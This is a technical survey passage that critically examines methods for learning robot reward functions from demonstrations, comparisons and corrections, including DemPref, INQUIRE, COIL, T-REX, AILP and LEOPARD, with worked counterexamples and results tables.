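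## Which should come first, and when to stop asking

DemPref collects demonstrations before asking questions, but a robot could also ask questions first. Bıyık and colleagues prove a theorem in favour of DemPref's order and derive a rule for when to stop asking. Both proofs work for a single question, but each has a gap when the learner asks several.

### The theorem on order

The theorem compares two learners that choose their questions by information gain and end up with the same demonstrations D and the same number of answers. The first sees D before asking any questions, while the second receives D only at the end. According to the theorem, the first learner gains at least as much information about the weights w.

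In the proof, I(w; D) is the information that D gives about w, in bits, and I(w; A | D) is the further information that a set of answers A gives once the learner has D. Let A₁ be the answers to questions chosen after the demonstrations, and A₂ the answers to questions chosen without them.

I(w; D, A₁) = I(w; D) + I(w; A₁ | D)

≥ I(w; D) + I(w; A₂ | D)

= I(w; D, A₂)

The first line splits the total into the information from the demonstrations and the information the answers add. The second line swaps in the questions chosen without the demonstrations. I(w; D) stays the same because the person gives the same demonstrations either way. The other term cannot increase, because the learner chose the questions behind A₁ to be the most informative ones given D. The last line recombines the two terms.

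In the four-candidate example, a learner that asks one question before seeing the demonstration chooses the question at the 45° line. Once the learner has seen the demonstration, that question gives 0.14 bits less information than the one at the 75° line.

The proof also assumes that a demonstration would be the same whenever it was given. This is reasonable for a demonstration recorded in advance, but not for one given by a person who responds to what the robot has learned so far. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) compares three ways for a robot to request a demonstration: with no context, after showing the behaviour it has learned, or after explaining in words which feature it is unsure about. Demonstrations requested with an explanation recovered the reward significantly better than passively collected ones. A robot can only give such an explanation once it has learned something, so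 a later demonstration can be more useful than an early one.

### Why a series of questions is different

With several questions, the second line of the proof holds only if the questions behind A₁ are the best as a set. DemPref chooses them one at a time, and the best single question isn't always part of the best pair. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that choosing questions this way by information gain has no theoretical guarantee, but they don't apply this caveat to the theorem on order.

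The four-candidate example is a counterexample, although Bıyık and colleagues do not discuss it. Suppose the person answers without mistakes and the learner may ask exactly two questions.

| Order | First question | Second question | Average uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, then demonstration | 45° line | 15° or 75° line, depending on the answer | 0 bits |
| Demonstration, then questions | 75° line | 45° line, if the person is not at 90° | 0.18 bits |

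The learner that asks first always identifies the right candidate, so the demonstration gives it no further information. The learner that starts with the demonstration then tests 90°, because that question is worth the most by itself. It gives a 24% chance that the person is at 0° or 30°, and in that case two questions are not enough to tell which. In this example, the opposite of the theorem's inequality holds.

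The theorem would hold if the learner planned both questions together, since it would then start with the 45° line even after the demonstration. The failure is also mild, because a learner that may keep asking until it is certain still needs fewer questions on average if it starts with the demonstration, 1.9 instead of 2. Starting with demonstrations is therefore a good rule of thumb, and experiments are needed to show how much the order matters.

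### One demonstration, early or late

Bıyık and colleagues tested whether a demonstration should come before or after the questions, using the four simulated tasks in which they had compared information gain with volume removal. They ran each condition 100 times with random true rewards. One learner received a single demonstration and then asked 15 questions. Another asked 15 questions without a demonstration, and after each answer the researchers calculated how well it would score if it received the demonstration at that point. A third never received a demonstration.

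Starting with the demonstration gave consistently higher scores than starting with the comparisons, but the differences were small, especially on Fetch, which has the fewest features. Leaving the demonstration out lowered scores much more than putting it second. The researchers used one demonstration because more would have raised the scores for both orders and narrowed the gap between them further.

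The demonstration was unrealistically good. Because it contained no human error, the researchers set β_D to 0.2, ten times their usual value. A weaker demonstration would change the belief less, so choosing questions after it would probably help even less. If nobody is available to demonstrate yet, a robot loses little by starting with questions, and it should still use a demonstration that arrives late.

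### A rule for stopping

The stopping rule gives each question Q a cost c(Q), which might stand for the time it takes to answer or the number of similar questions the person has already seen. The learner looks for the question with the largest value of

information gain − c(Q)

and stops if even this value is negative. Bıyık and colleagues claim that stopping is optimal exactly when this happens.

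The first half of the claim is easy, because asking a question worth at least its cost loses nothing on average. The second half is that when no single question is worth its cost, no series of questions is either. The proof adds up the information from a series, counting only what each question adds to the earlier answers. It then replaces each of these amounts with what the question would be worth if the learner asked it now. This can't lower the total, because earlier answers make later ones partly redundant. Since each question would be worth less than its cost if asked now, the whole series is worth less than its total cost.

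The replacement is valid for questions fixed in advance. But the learner chooses each question after hearing the last answer, and can use that answer to choose a better question. Suppose the candidates at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90° have probabilities of 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3, the person makes no mistakes, and the stopping rule subtracts 0.95 bits for each question. The questions at the 45° and 75° lines are each worth 0.92 bits and the one at 15° is worth 0.65, so under the rule the learner stops. If it asked at the 45° line anyway, either answer would leave two equally likely candidates, and a question between them is worth a full bit. The two questions together are worth 1.92 bits, and the rule subtracts 1.90 for them, so asking both is slightly better than stopping.

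The rule can therefore stop too early, though it never continues when it should stop. The loss in this example is only 0.02 bits, and the rule is much easier to apply than searching every possible series.

Costs also change what the theorem on order guarantees. Bıyık and colleagues write that it still holds, but a learner that weighs information against cost may choose a lower-cost question over a more informative one. Even for a single question, the argument then guarantees only a better balance of information and cost, not more information.

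### What a minute is worth in bits

Their main test used a cost that favours questions about one feature at a time, since such questions may be easier to interpret:

c(Q) = ε − (largest feature difference) + (second-largest feature difference)

In the running example, a choice between 2.2 more progress and 0.6 more clearance has a cost of ε − 1.6. A choice between 1.6 more progress and 1.6 more clearance has a cost of ε, because the two features differ by the same amount. The formula subtracts a quantity in feature units from one in bits, so measuring a distance in centimetres instead of metres would change which questions have a high cost.

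To set ε, the researchers simulated 100 people. For each, they found the first point at which the score had stayed within a band 0.02 wide for three questions in a row, and calculated the ε that would have made the rule stop there. They then used the average ε on 100 new simulated people. In all four tasks, the rule stopped near the point where the running total of information minus cost was highest. Results were similar when every question had the same cost.

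This is good evidence that the rule works as the formula specifies, but it doesn't help much with choosing ε. The researchers could see when the score levelled off only because they knew the true weights, which nobody knows for a real person. An ε chosen this way also reflects how fast the learner improves and ignores how much the person's time is worth, so someone in a hurry would get the same number of questions as someone with a free afternoon.

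Another problem with counting bits is that some of them don't affect what the robot does. In the lorry example, once the learner has narrowed clearance's weight to between two-thirds and twice that of progress, all the remaining weights imply that the car should wait for a gap, but a question could still provide nearly one bit. The answer might matter on another road, or never. How much information should justify a question depends on what the robot will do with it, which the stopping rule doesn't take into account.

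### When the robot can request a demonstration

In the theorem, demonstrations are passive, meaning the person provides them and the robot has no control over them. If the robot can ask for a demonstration at any time, the request becomes another kind of question. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the best order may then depend on how informative each source is and how much effort it takes.

In eight grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues let a learner choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison based on information gain. Demonstrations were best early, when the learner knew little about the reward, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning. They note that earlier methods had fixed this order by hand. But the learner ruled out every reward inconsistent with any response, which makes sense only if people never make mistakes.

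When people are less reliable, it can be better to ask for comparisons first, because they can provide more information than demonstrations even at the start, as in the simulations by Ghosal and colleagues.

Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023), in *INQUIRE*, extended the choice to four kinds of request and present their algorithm as the first to optimise over all of them on a common scale of information gain. Every response divides a set of trajectories into some that the person accepts and some that the person rejects. The probability of a response is then

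P(response | w) = Σ over accepted of exp(β w·Φ(ξ)) / Σ over accepted and rejected of exp(β w·Φ(ξ))

| Request | Accepted | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The demonstrated trajectory | All other trajectories | 20 |
| Correction of a trajectory the robot shows | The corrected version | The original | 15 |
| Comparison | The chosen trajectory | The other one | 10 |
| Approval or disapproval of one trajectory | If approved, that trajectory | If approved, all others | 5 |

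Disapproval swaps the two sets in the last row. "All other trajectories" means a sample the program generates by choosing actions at random. Unlike DemPref's prior, this formula keeps the normalising term for demonstrations, at least approximately.

For each new request, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It samples trajectories from the robot's current situation and calculates their rewards under many candidate weights.
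2. For each kind of request, it finds the version with the highest expected information gain.
3. It makes the best request overall and adds the person's response to its data.
4. It starts again from random weights and adjusts each set to fit all the responses so far.

The scale is not entirely uniform across requests. For corrections, the formula in the main text gives the probability that the person prefers the corrected version to the original. A fair comparison with the other requests requires these probabilities to add up to 1 over all the corrections a person could make, but they don't. Without an adjustment, the learner would ask for corrections almost every time. It didn't in the experiments, so the program presumably makes one. In addition, Step 4 produces a collection of best fits instead of samples from a belief, and their spread is only a rough guide to how uncertain the learner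 should be.

### Dividing by the logarithm of the cost

INQUIRE can choose requests by information gain alone, or it can account for the costs in the table by dividing each request's information gain by the logarithm of its cost. A demonstration has twice the cost of a comparison, but log 20 is only 1.3 times log 10, so INQUIRE chooses the demonstration if it provides over 30% more information.

Dividing by the logarithm of the cost instead of the cost itself can change which request the robot makes. In the lorry example at β = 20, a demonstration yields 1.05 bits and the best comparison yields 0.76. Dividing by the logarithms of their costs gives scores of 0.35 and 0.33, so the robot requests a demonstration. Dividing by the costs themselves would give 0.053 and 0.076, and the robot would request a comparison.

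The logarithm also makes the choice depend on the unit of cost. If the same costs were in minutes and a designer converted them to seconds, a demonstration would need only 11% more information than a comparison to be chosen. A cost of 1 would mean dividing by zero. The robot also can't use the ratio to decide when to stop, because the ratio stays positive however little the robot would learn from a request. Fitzgerald and colleagues stop after a fixed number of requests. They describe their costs as an example and expect designers to choose others for each application.

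### What INQUIRE chose

The tests of INQUIRE used four simulated problems, which were estimating eight numbers directly, controlling an abstract system (eight weights), landing a spacecraft (four weights), and arranging toppings on a pizza (four weights). A program acted as the teacher and always gave the best response it could find. Every problem except the first had one version in which the robot's starting situation changed with each request and another in which it stayed the same for all 20 requests.

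When INQUIRE chose requests only by how much information they would provide, it started with one demonstration and then switched to comparisons in all three problems that allowed demonstrations. It occasionally returned to demonstrations in the landing problem. In the estimation problem, which didn't allow demonstrations, it chose corrections for the first 14 to 18 requests and then comparisons. When it also accounted for the cost of requests, its choices were more varied and included approval-or-disapproval requests much more often.

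So a robot that was free to choose its own requests largely arrived at DemPref's order without being programmed to. The conditions favoured that result, because the teacher made no mistakes and the learner assumed β = 20 for every kind of request. Fitzgerald and colleagues recommend that future work use a separate β for each kind, since people's errors probably depend on what the robot asks them to do.

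INQUIRE learned more accurate rewards on average than DemPref and than learners limited to one kind of request. Its advantage was clearest when the situation never changed. DemPref always began with three demonstrations, which wasted requests in that setting because a second demonstration from the same starting point is likely to be almost identical to the first. Fitzgerald and colleagues conclude that adapting the kind of request works better than following a fixed order.

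The comparison doesn't isolate that benefit. The study's version of DemPref chose its questions by volume removal, while INQUIRE used information gain, which was already known to work better. A fairer baseline would have taken one demonstration and then chosen comparisons by information gain. INQUIRE did nearly the same thing in most of the problems, so the two would probably have performed about equally well. The freedom to choose the type of question may matter more when some types take more effort to answer or when demonstrations turn out badly, but the study had no human participants, so it couldn't show this.

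### Help while the robot is working

Later systems apply the same idea to other decisions. *REALM* (Hagenow and Shah, 2025) has a robot choose what help to request in the middle of a task, without learning a reward. The robot samples many possible continuations from its policy and estimates how much uncertainty would remain after each kind of help. If the continuations form two distinct paths, the person only needs to choose between them. If they vary along one direction, the person can make a correction along that direction. If they scatter widely, the person takes over the controls.

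To keep the robot from always asking the person to take full control, Hagenow and Shah multiply the value of each kind of help by a penalty factor. They adjusted these factors by hand until the requests seemed right, which took fewer than ten attempts, and settled on 0.954 for a choice, 0.885 for a correction and 0.862 for taking over. In a study with ten people, the robot picked up a workpiece, fitted it into a holder and dropped it into a bin. Participants needed significantly less time and input than with a robot that could only hand over control, and seven of the ten preferred the new system. These factors suited one task and one set of controls, so a new robot would need its own.

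### Counting the cost of future work

*Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents COIL, a planner that measures human effort and the robot's mistakes on a single scale and minimises their total over a list of upcoming tasks. It does not express the value of time in bits. For each object it has to move, the robot can ask the person to teach it by demonstration, ask which option the person prefers, or leave the job to the person. The preference request offers all the options at once instead of a pair.

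COIL asks about a preference only if

cost of asking + expected cost of the plan after the answer ≤ cost of the current plan

A question is useful only if its answer could change the plan, no matter how much information the answer would provide. Judging questions this way solves the problem in the lorry example, where a learner could keep asking after it had enough information to choose a plan.

In the main simulation, a preference request costs 20, a job done by the robot 10 and a job done by the person 80. If teaching costs 100, learning to handle an object that appears n times costs 120 + 10n, and leaving it to the person costs 80n, so teaching has the lower total cost when the object appears at least twice. If teaching costs 200, the object must appear at least four times. If teaching costs 50, the two options cost the same for an object that appears once.

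The table gives average total costs over 30 sequences of 15 objects. The threshold planner also plans ahead for teaching, but it asks about preferences whenever its confidence is low. The information gain learner follows the same principle as INQUIRE.

| Cost of teaching | COIL | Threshold planner | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 631 | 631 | 631 |
| 100 | 840 | 893 | 974 |
| 200 | 1,158 | 1,200 | 1,310 |

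At a teaching cost of 50, all the methods tied, as expected from the arithmetic. At 100, the information gain learner still asked the person to teach it every kind of object, including kinds that would never appear again. COIL's lead over the threshold planner was significant at 100 but not at 200. Vats and colleagues designed the information gain learner because existing methods handle only one task. A better design might narrow the gap.

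On a real conveyor belt with 20 objects per run, COIL averaged 1.5 preference requests, compared with 14 for the threshold planner. The threshold planner often asked about objects that it then left to the person. In one run, the robot could not learn to pick up a white mug, possibly because its shiny surface caused problems for the camera. COIL lowered its estimate of how well teaching works and left all the mugs to the person, while the threshold planner kept asking for more lessons.

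COIL needs the list of tasks in advance and assumes that preferences are fixed choices from a short list. Its savings are also calculated from costs the researchers assigned. Vats and colleagues cite an earlier argument that frequent changes of context make a robot's questions more tiring. A fixed cost per request leaves out this effect. The concern applies even more to INQUIRE, which may request a demonstration, a comparison and an approval in quick succession.

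## Neural network rewards: demonstrations counted as comparisons

DemPref and INQUIRE learn so few weights that random samples can represent the probability distribution over them. A reward network has thousands of parameters or more, too many for any practical number of samples to cover, and many parameter settings compute the same reward. Most methods therefore keep only one or a few networks that fit the feedback well, though some, such as Zhou and Biyik's filter, approximate the distribution.

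Demonstrations cause a further difficulty because the Boltzmann model divides by a sum over every trajectory the person could have produced. With four possible moves at each of 250 steps, there are about 10¹⁵⁰ sequences of moves. The learner would also have to recompute the sum after every training step, because each step changes the network's reward for every trajectory. DemPref can drop the sum, though this introduces some bias, because its weights have to stay inside a ball of radius 1. A network has no such limit, so without the sum it could fit any demonstration by raising the reward of all trajectories together.

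Jeon and colleagues list several earlier approximations of the sum. Some replace it with a simple formula that holds near the demonstration, and others estimate it from a sample of trajectories. DeepIRL, a common method for fitting a network to demonstrations, raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of whatever the agent currently does. The network can always widen this gap, so the loss has no lower bound. When Brown, Ek and Mullins used DeepIRL as a baseline in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, they therefore had to set the number of training passes in advance.

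A demonstration is easier to handle if the learner counts it as the winner against a limited set of rivals. Writing R for the network's total reward for a trajectory, d for the demonstration and S for the set of rivals:

P(d wins) = exp(βR(d)) / [exp(βR(d)) + Σ over ξ in S of exp(βR(ξ))]

When the demonstration is compared with only one alternative, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, and the network can train on it just as it trains on a person's answers. But the designer, rather than the person, decides which alternatives count as worse than the demonstration, and a poor choice teaches the network very little or something false.

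### Which trajectories the demonstration has beaten

Reward-rational choice, the framework of Jeon and colleagues, treats a demonstration as a choice among all the trajectories the person could have demonstrated. To interpret any piece of feedback, the learner lists the options the person had and works out which trajectory each one leads to. For example, someone who switches a robot off halfway through a movement could have left it alone, so the learner records a comparison in which the interrupted movement is preferred to the complete one. The learner multiplies the probabilities of all the feedback together, with a separate β for each kind. The kind of feedback can also be evidence, since a person who switches the robot off could have corrected it instead.

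This clearly defines what a demonstration means, but using it with a neural network reward still requires the sum that nobody can compute. Brown, Ek and Mullins add that the framework can't express a ranking or a demonstration of what not to do.

Mehta and Losey, in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, compare each demonstration only with slightly deformed copies of it, and train several reward networks to score the original above the copies. Corrections and rankings train the same networks. When the robot asks for a ranking, it picks movements that should reduce its uncertainty about the reward. It then finds its own movement by constrained optimisation, which relies on the known mechanics of the arm and avoids lengthy trial and error next to a person.

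Brown, Ek and Mullins object that this works only in robotics and loses the information that a demonstration is also better than most distant trajectories. A network could also satisfy many of the comparisons by rewarding smoothness, because random noise makes a movement jerkier. Nearby trajectories are also the most likely to improve on the demonstration. If a driver habitually follows too closely, about half of all small changes to the gap would be improvements, but the network learns to score those improvements lower than the demonstration.

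*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) presents T-REX, a method that compares demonstrations only with each other. It requires a ranking of the demonstrations, and each one counts as better than those ranked below it. Suppose three demonstrations show a simulated robot running at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, with the fastest ranked best. A network that learns from this ranking to reward speed will probably give an even higher reward to 4 metres per second, which nobody demonstrated. In tests on three simulated locomotion tasks, the T-REX policies significantly outperformed the poor demonstrations at every stage of two tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper.

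The ranking doesn't have to come from a person judging each pair. *SLOT-V* (2022) adapted T-REX to robot movements that already had a score for legibility, meaning how easily an observer can tell what the robot is trying to do. *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences* (Taranovic, Kupcsik and colleagues, 2023) describes a later method that trains an imitation policy, adds different amounts of noise to it, and generates its own comparisons from the results.

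T-REX extrapolates from a trend that may not continue. For example, the robot might fall over at 4 metres per second. The ranked demonstrations contain nothing that the agent has tried, so if the agent finds behaviour that the network wrongly scores highly, no comparison in the training data corrects the score. This is the main reason to use the agent's own behaviour as the rival.

### A discriminator is not a stable reward

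Adversarial imitation learning already compares demonstrations with the agent's own behavior. It trains a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from the agent's, and rewards the agent for actions that look like the demonstrator's. Taranovic and colleagues wanted to train the same network on pairwise comparisons as well, but found that the two kinds of training conflict.

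Suppose a demonstrator brakes at a yellow light 80% of the time and the agent brakes 50%. The discriminator's score for an action is the logarithm of the ratio of the demonstrator's probability of taking it to the agent's, which is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for braking and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for driving on. Once the agent also brakes 80% of the time, both scores are 0, so the discriminator no longer favours braking. But a person who said that braking was better still thinks so, and training on that answer now conflicts with training on the demonstrations.

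AILP, the method of Taranovic and colleagues, adds the logarithm of the agent's probability back to the score before checking it against the comparisons. Braking then scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 and driving on scores ln 0.2 = −1.61, whatever probabilities the agent gives them. The loss penalises the network only when a rejected trajectory has a higher total than the preferred one. Taranovic and colleagues found this loss more stable than the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which keeps pushing two totals apart after their order is right. When they trained the agent, however, they used the score without the added logarithm as its reward, because that term tended to dominate.

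AILP doesn't need feedback in a fixed order, and its demonstrations can be imperfect. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) adapts AILP to generate traffic for training a simulated driver, with recorded traffic as the demonstrations. Over five runs, the driver had an average crash rate of 0.29, compared with 0.34 after training on replayed traffic. The comparisons came from the driver's own scores, so the test doesn't show how well AILP learns from people.

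### LEOPARD's partial ordering

Brown, Ek and Mullins present LEOPARD, which puts demonstrations, failed demonstrations and the agent's behaviour into a single partial ordering. A partial ordering ranks some pairs of trajectories and leaves the others open. In LEOPARD, every good demonstration ranks above all of the agent's trajectories, which in turn rank above every failed demonstration. If someone has ranked the demonstrations, LEOPARD includes those ranks too. The order among the agent's own trajectories stays open until a person compares them. Each answer forms a separate ordering of two clips, so contradictory answers don't make the whole ordering impossible.

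For each trajectory ξ in an ordering, the learner computes the probability that it beats everything below it:

P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / [exp(βR(ξ)) + Σ over ξ′ below ξ of exp(βR(ξ′))]

The loss is the negative logarithm of the product of these probabilities. A trajectory with nothing ranked below it has a probability of 1, so it adds nothing to the loss.

The table gives the loss for three made-up sets of rewards, with β = 1. Each set contains the rewards for one failed demonstration, one trajectory from the agent and one good demonstration.

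| Reward of failed, agent's and good trajectory | Good one beats both others | Agent's beats the failed one | Product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 1.79 |
| 0, −1, 2 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 1.48 |
| −1, 0, 2 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.48 |

In the second row, the network gives the good demonstration the highest reward but gives the agent's behaviour a lower reward than the failure. Swapping the last two rewards cuts the loss from 1.48 to 0.48. If a person then compares two of the agent's clips, the learner multiplies the likelihood by one more Bradley–Terry probability.

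Brown, Ek and Mullins prove that if the loss is below ln 2, about 0.69, the reward agrees with every part of the feedback. If the reward ranked any pair the wrong way round, one of the probabilities would be at most 1/2, and that alone would make the loss at least ln 2. This threshold is hard to reach in practice because the loss is summed over all the feedback. With 256 comparisons, the network would have to give each answer a probability of about 99.7% on average, which it can't do if some answers contradict others.

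Each demonstration needs its own probability in the product. A single probability that a choice among all the trajectories lands on any demonstration can be high even when the network scores one demonstration below the agent's behaviour. For example, if two good demonstrations have rewards of 5 and −2 and the agent's trajectory has 0, the single probability gives a loss of less than 0.01. LEOPARD's loss is 2.13, nearly all of it from the demonstration with reward −2. If that demonstration shows a halfway stage, the agent would lose reward by moving to it from its current behaviour, so it might never reach the best behaviour. Using a single probability also raises the reward of whichever demonstration the network already scores highest, so a random difference at the start of training grows.

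Training starts with an agent that acts at random, then repeats four steps eight times:

1. The person compares clips, mostly from the agent's latest behaviour.
2. The agent's new trajectories join the pool of everything it has done so far.
3. The reward network trains on all the demonstrations, the pool and all the answers so far.
4. The agent trains on the new reward by reinforcement learning, which produces the next trajectories.

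Step 3 ends when the loss has changed by less than 10% three times in a row. An additional penalty discourages rewards that jump from one time step to the next, because a smooth reward is easier for the agent to learn from.

Demonstrations don't necessarily outweigh the comparisons, even though a good demonstration has to earn more reward than many rivals. Demonstrations last up to 1,000 steps, while the compared clips last at most 32. With β = 1, an extra reward of 0.01 per step adds up to 10 over 1,000 steps, enough for a demonstration to be preferred to a single rival with near certainty. A 32-step clip would need an extra 0.31 per step to reach the same total. So the network can fit the demonstrations with very small differences in reward per step and then learn mainly from the comparisons, which are harder to fit.

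### Four simulated tasks

Brown, Ek and Mullins tested LEOPARD on four standard simulated tasks. Half Cheetah is a running robot with two legs, and Ant is one with four. Lunar Lander is the landing task from the DemPref experiments, but with a different reward. In Cliff Walking, an agent on a grid has to reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. It loses 1 point per step and 100 per fall, and earns 5 points for every step it spends at the goal.

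The demonstrations and comparisons were simulated, with no human participants. Good demonstrations came from the best of several agents trained to maximize the true reward, and failed ones came from agents trained to minimize it. A program compared the clips, making errors at a realistic rate. Each result is an average over 16 runs with different random seeds.

The researchers tested LEOPARD against two baselines, AILP and the two-step method of fitting a network to demonstrations with DeepIRL and then training it further on comparisons. All three methods received the same mixture of data, for example four demonstrations and 256 comparisons on Half Cheetah. The table also shows each baseline's results with twice as many demonstrations and no comparisons. For the baselines, it gives the best average score from the four or five training lengths the researchers tried.

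| Task | LEOPARD, mixture | Two-step, mixture | AILP, mixture | DeepIRL, demonstrations only | AILP, demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 5,650 | 1,540 | 25 | 1,790 | −45 |
| Cliff Walking | 670 | 1 | −172 | 849 | 554 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 | −1,720 | −684 | −159 | −100 |
| Ant | 2,630 | −766 | 150 | 1,780 | 555 |

LEOPARD won by a wide margin on every task with the mixture. The researchers chose the best training length for each rival, which made the test harder for LEOPARD, but other choices made it easier. They set the amounts of feedback by finding how much LEOPARD needed to do moderately well. Only LEOPARD could use a ranking of the demonstrations. It also had the smoothness penalty, and the published scores don't separate these advantages from the benefit of using both sources together. The version of AILP in this test lacked the original's initial exploration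 phase and its rule for choosing which clips to compare. Brown, Ek and Mullins argue that LEOPARD could use both too, so leaving them out makes the comparison fairer as a test of loss functions, but AILP's low scores are little evidence of how the complete method would do.

### Does later training erase the demonstrations?

Brown, Ek and Mullins object to the two-step recipe because the second step can erase what only the demonstrations showed. Suppose demonstrations teach a driving network to penalise leaving the road. If the agent then stays on the road in every clip, no answer depends on that penalty, so the comparisons don't maintain it. Training usually includes regularisation, which continually pushes parameters towards small values and would shrink the penalty. If the penalty shrank by 1% per training step, only 37% of it would remain after 100 steps. The agent might then start leaving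 the road, and the person would have to use comparisons to reteach what they had already demonstrated.

The paper cites DemPref and the Atari work as examples of the recipe, but neither has this fault, because the demonstrations influence learning until the end in both. The objection applies to a single network trained on one source and then only on the other.

The scores are consistent with forgetting. The two-step recipe, with half as many demonstrations and a second stage of comparisons, did worse than DeepIRL on demonstrations alone in all four tasks, though only slightly on Half Cheetah. On Ant, the score fell from 1,780 to −766. The recipe probably did even worse on Cliff Walking than the table shows, because the researchers left out runs with extremely low scores on that task. This removed 7 of the 16 runs behind the recipe's best result and only 2 of LEOPARD's.

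AILP's scores make forgetting a less convincing explanation. AILP trains on both sources throughout, so it has no second stage in which to forget the first, yet it also did much worse on three tasks when comparisons replaced half of its demonstrations. Both rival methods may need more demonstrations, or may have trained badly on comparisons with these settings. A direct test for forgetting would check whether the network still scores the demonstrations above the agent's early behaviour after the second stage. The paper doesn't report this test. It mentions a run on Half Cheetah with the two stages reversed, which would have shown whether the network always forgets what it learned from the earlier source, but gives no scores for it.

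Forgetting is therefore a plausible risk, but these experiments don't show that it happens. The learner can easily avoid it by continuing to include the demonstrations in every round of training, since there are usually few of them.

### Half of each source, or all of one

Brown, Ek and Mullins also asked which mixture of feedback works best for LEOPARD under a fixed budget. On Half Cheetah, the options were 512 comparisons, eight demonstrations, or 256 comparisons and four demonstrations. The table gives average scores with standard errors.

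| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 ± 574 | −252 ± 2 | −163 ± 20 | 1,510 ± 491 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 ± 555 | 580 ± 199 | −34 ± 26 | 3,000 ± 390 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 ± 386 | 670 ± 116 | −140 ± 50 | 2,630 ± 322 |
| Good and failed demonstrations | 2,870 ± 609 | 883 ± 79 | −169 ± 107 | 754 ± 339 |
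| All three | 3,640 ± 603 | 514 ± 133 | −120 ± 11 | 1,580 ± 296 |

According to the paper's text, the full mixture does best on Cliff Walking, but in its table good and failed demonstrations rank first and the full mixture ranks fourth.

Combining comparisons with good demonstrations was never clearly better than using the whole budget for good demonstrations. The two approaches did about equally well on three tasks, and demonstrations alone scored higher on Lunar Lander. The combination was still a safe choice, since it came first or second on three tasks and third on the other. However, these demonstrations were close to ideal, so comparisons would probably help more if real people gave the demonstrations.

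Agents trained on comparisons alone failed on Cliff Walking, even though the program that answered the comparisons gave credit for getting closer to the goal. They averaged −252 with hardly any variation, while an agent that avoids the cliff but never reaches the goal scores −250 over 250 steps. As in Montezuma's Revenge, demonstrations helped most where the agent was unlikely to find the reward by itself.

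Replacing half of the good demonstrations with failed ones lowered the score on every task except Cliff Walking. The failed demonstrations came from agents trying to do as badly as possible. On Half Cheetah, that probably means running backwards, and an agent learning to run forwards gains little from knowing that. On Cliff Walking, it means repeatedly stepping off the cliff, which is the mistake a learner has to avoid.

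The test also assumes a fixed budget. It shows that a failed demonstration is generally worth less than a good one, but robots usually produce failures without anyone setting out to collect them, so the practical question is whether adding them to the data helps.

### When the agent becomes better than the demonstrator

LEOPARD's ordering places a good demonstration above everything the agent does, including what it does later, so training penalizes an agent that outperforms the demonstrator. The loss lowers the reward of an agent's trajectory in proportion to that trajectory's share of the sum in the denominator, so the more the trajectory appears to improve on the demonstration, the more the loss lowers its reward. With β = 1 and a demonstration whose reward is 2, an agent's trajectory has a share of 12% if its reward is 0 and 73% if its reward is 3.

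Comparisons can't contradict the ordering directly, because in LEOPARD the person compares only pairs of the agent's own clips. The person can rank a new way of running above the agent's old one, but never above the demonstration. The network might then fit both the ordering and the comparisons by rewarding some harmless quirk of the demonstrator that the agent lacks. The experiments are probably a weak test of this problem, since the demonstrations came from the best of several agents trained on the true reward, which left the learner little room to outperform them.

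*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018) describes the same fault in a system that learns to follow instructions. Its reward model treats a fixed set of completed goals as positive examples and the states that the agent reaches as negative ones. As the agent improves, more of its negative examples are really successes, so the reward model becomes less accurate and the agent gets worse again. The remedy is to rank the agent's examples by the reward model's score and leave out the highest-scoring ones, which are probably successes. This requires a good guess of how many to leave out, because removing too many also removes the near misses from which the model would learn most.

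Other remedies come from methods that use the same kind of comparison. The Atari study's automatic labels use only the agent's first clips. T-REX makes no assumption about the agent. LEOPARD's formula allows a separate β for each ordering, so a designer could give the demonstrations a low β. The most direct remedy would be to let people compare demonstrations with the agent's recent behaviour, as DemPref does in iterated correction, and to remove a demonstration from the top of the ordering once people prefer the agent's behaviour to it.

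### Real failures and artificial ones

The last problem is what a network learns about bad behaviour when nearly all its examples are good. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three recent reward models that score videos of robots against a written description of the task. ReWind learns from expert recordings and uses altered copies of them as examples of failure. GVL uses a general-purpose model, GPT-5 in this test, to judge each video. Dopamine is a general-purpose model trained further on how far a robot has progressed through its task.

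The researchers checked how often each model ranked two attempts at a task in the same order as a human evaluator. The rankings matched 72% to 77% of the time for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% of the time for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. Guessing would match 50% of the time. In one example, a robot told to put a lid on the table without hitting a bowl knocked the lid into the bowl. All three models still gave it a high reward because the robot was making progress.

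Tian and colleagues blame the lack of real failures. Altering a successful recording doesn't reproduce the way a robot fails when it reacts to its own mistakes. This also calls for caution about using slightly deformed demonstrations as the alternatives to compare with a demonstration, although Mehta and Losey use them to teach one person's task, not to train a general reward model.

To test this explanation, the researchers gave GVL examples of failure in its prompt. Written descriptions made no significant difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, but didn't help with subtle ones. Also showing GVL how the reward should change during a failure raised accuracy by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks. The experiment also changed only the prompt,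 so it doesn't show how much a reward model would gain from training on failures.

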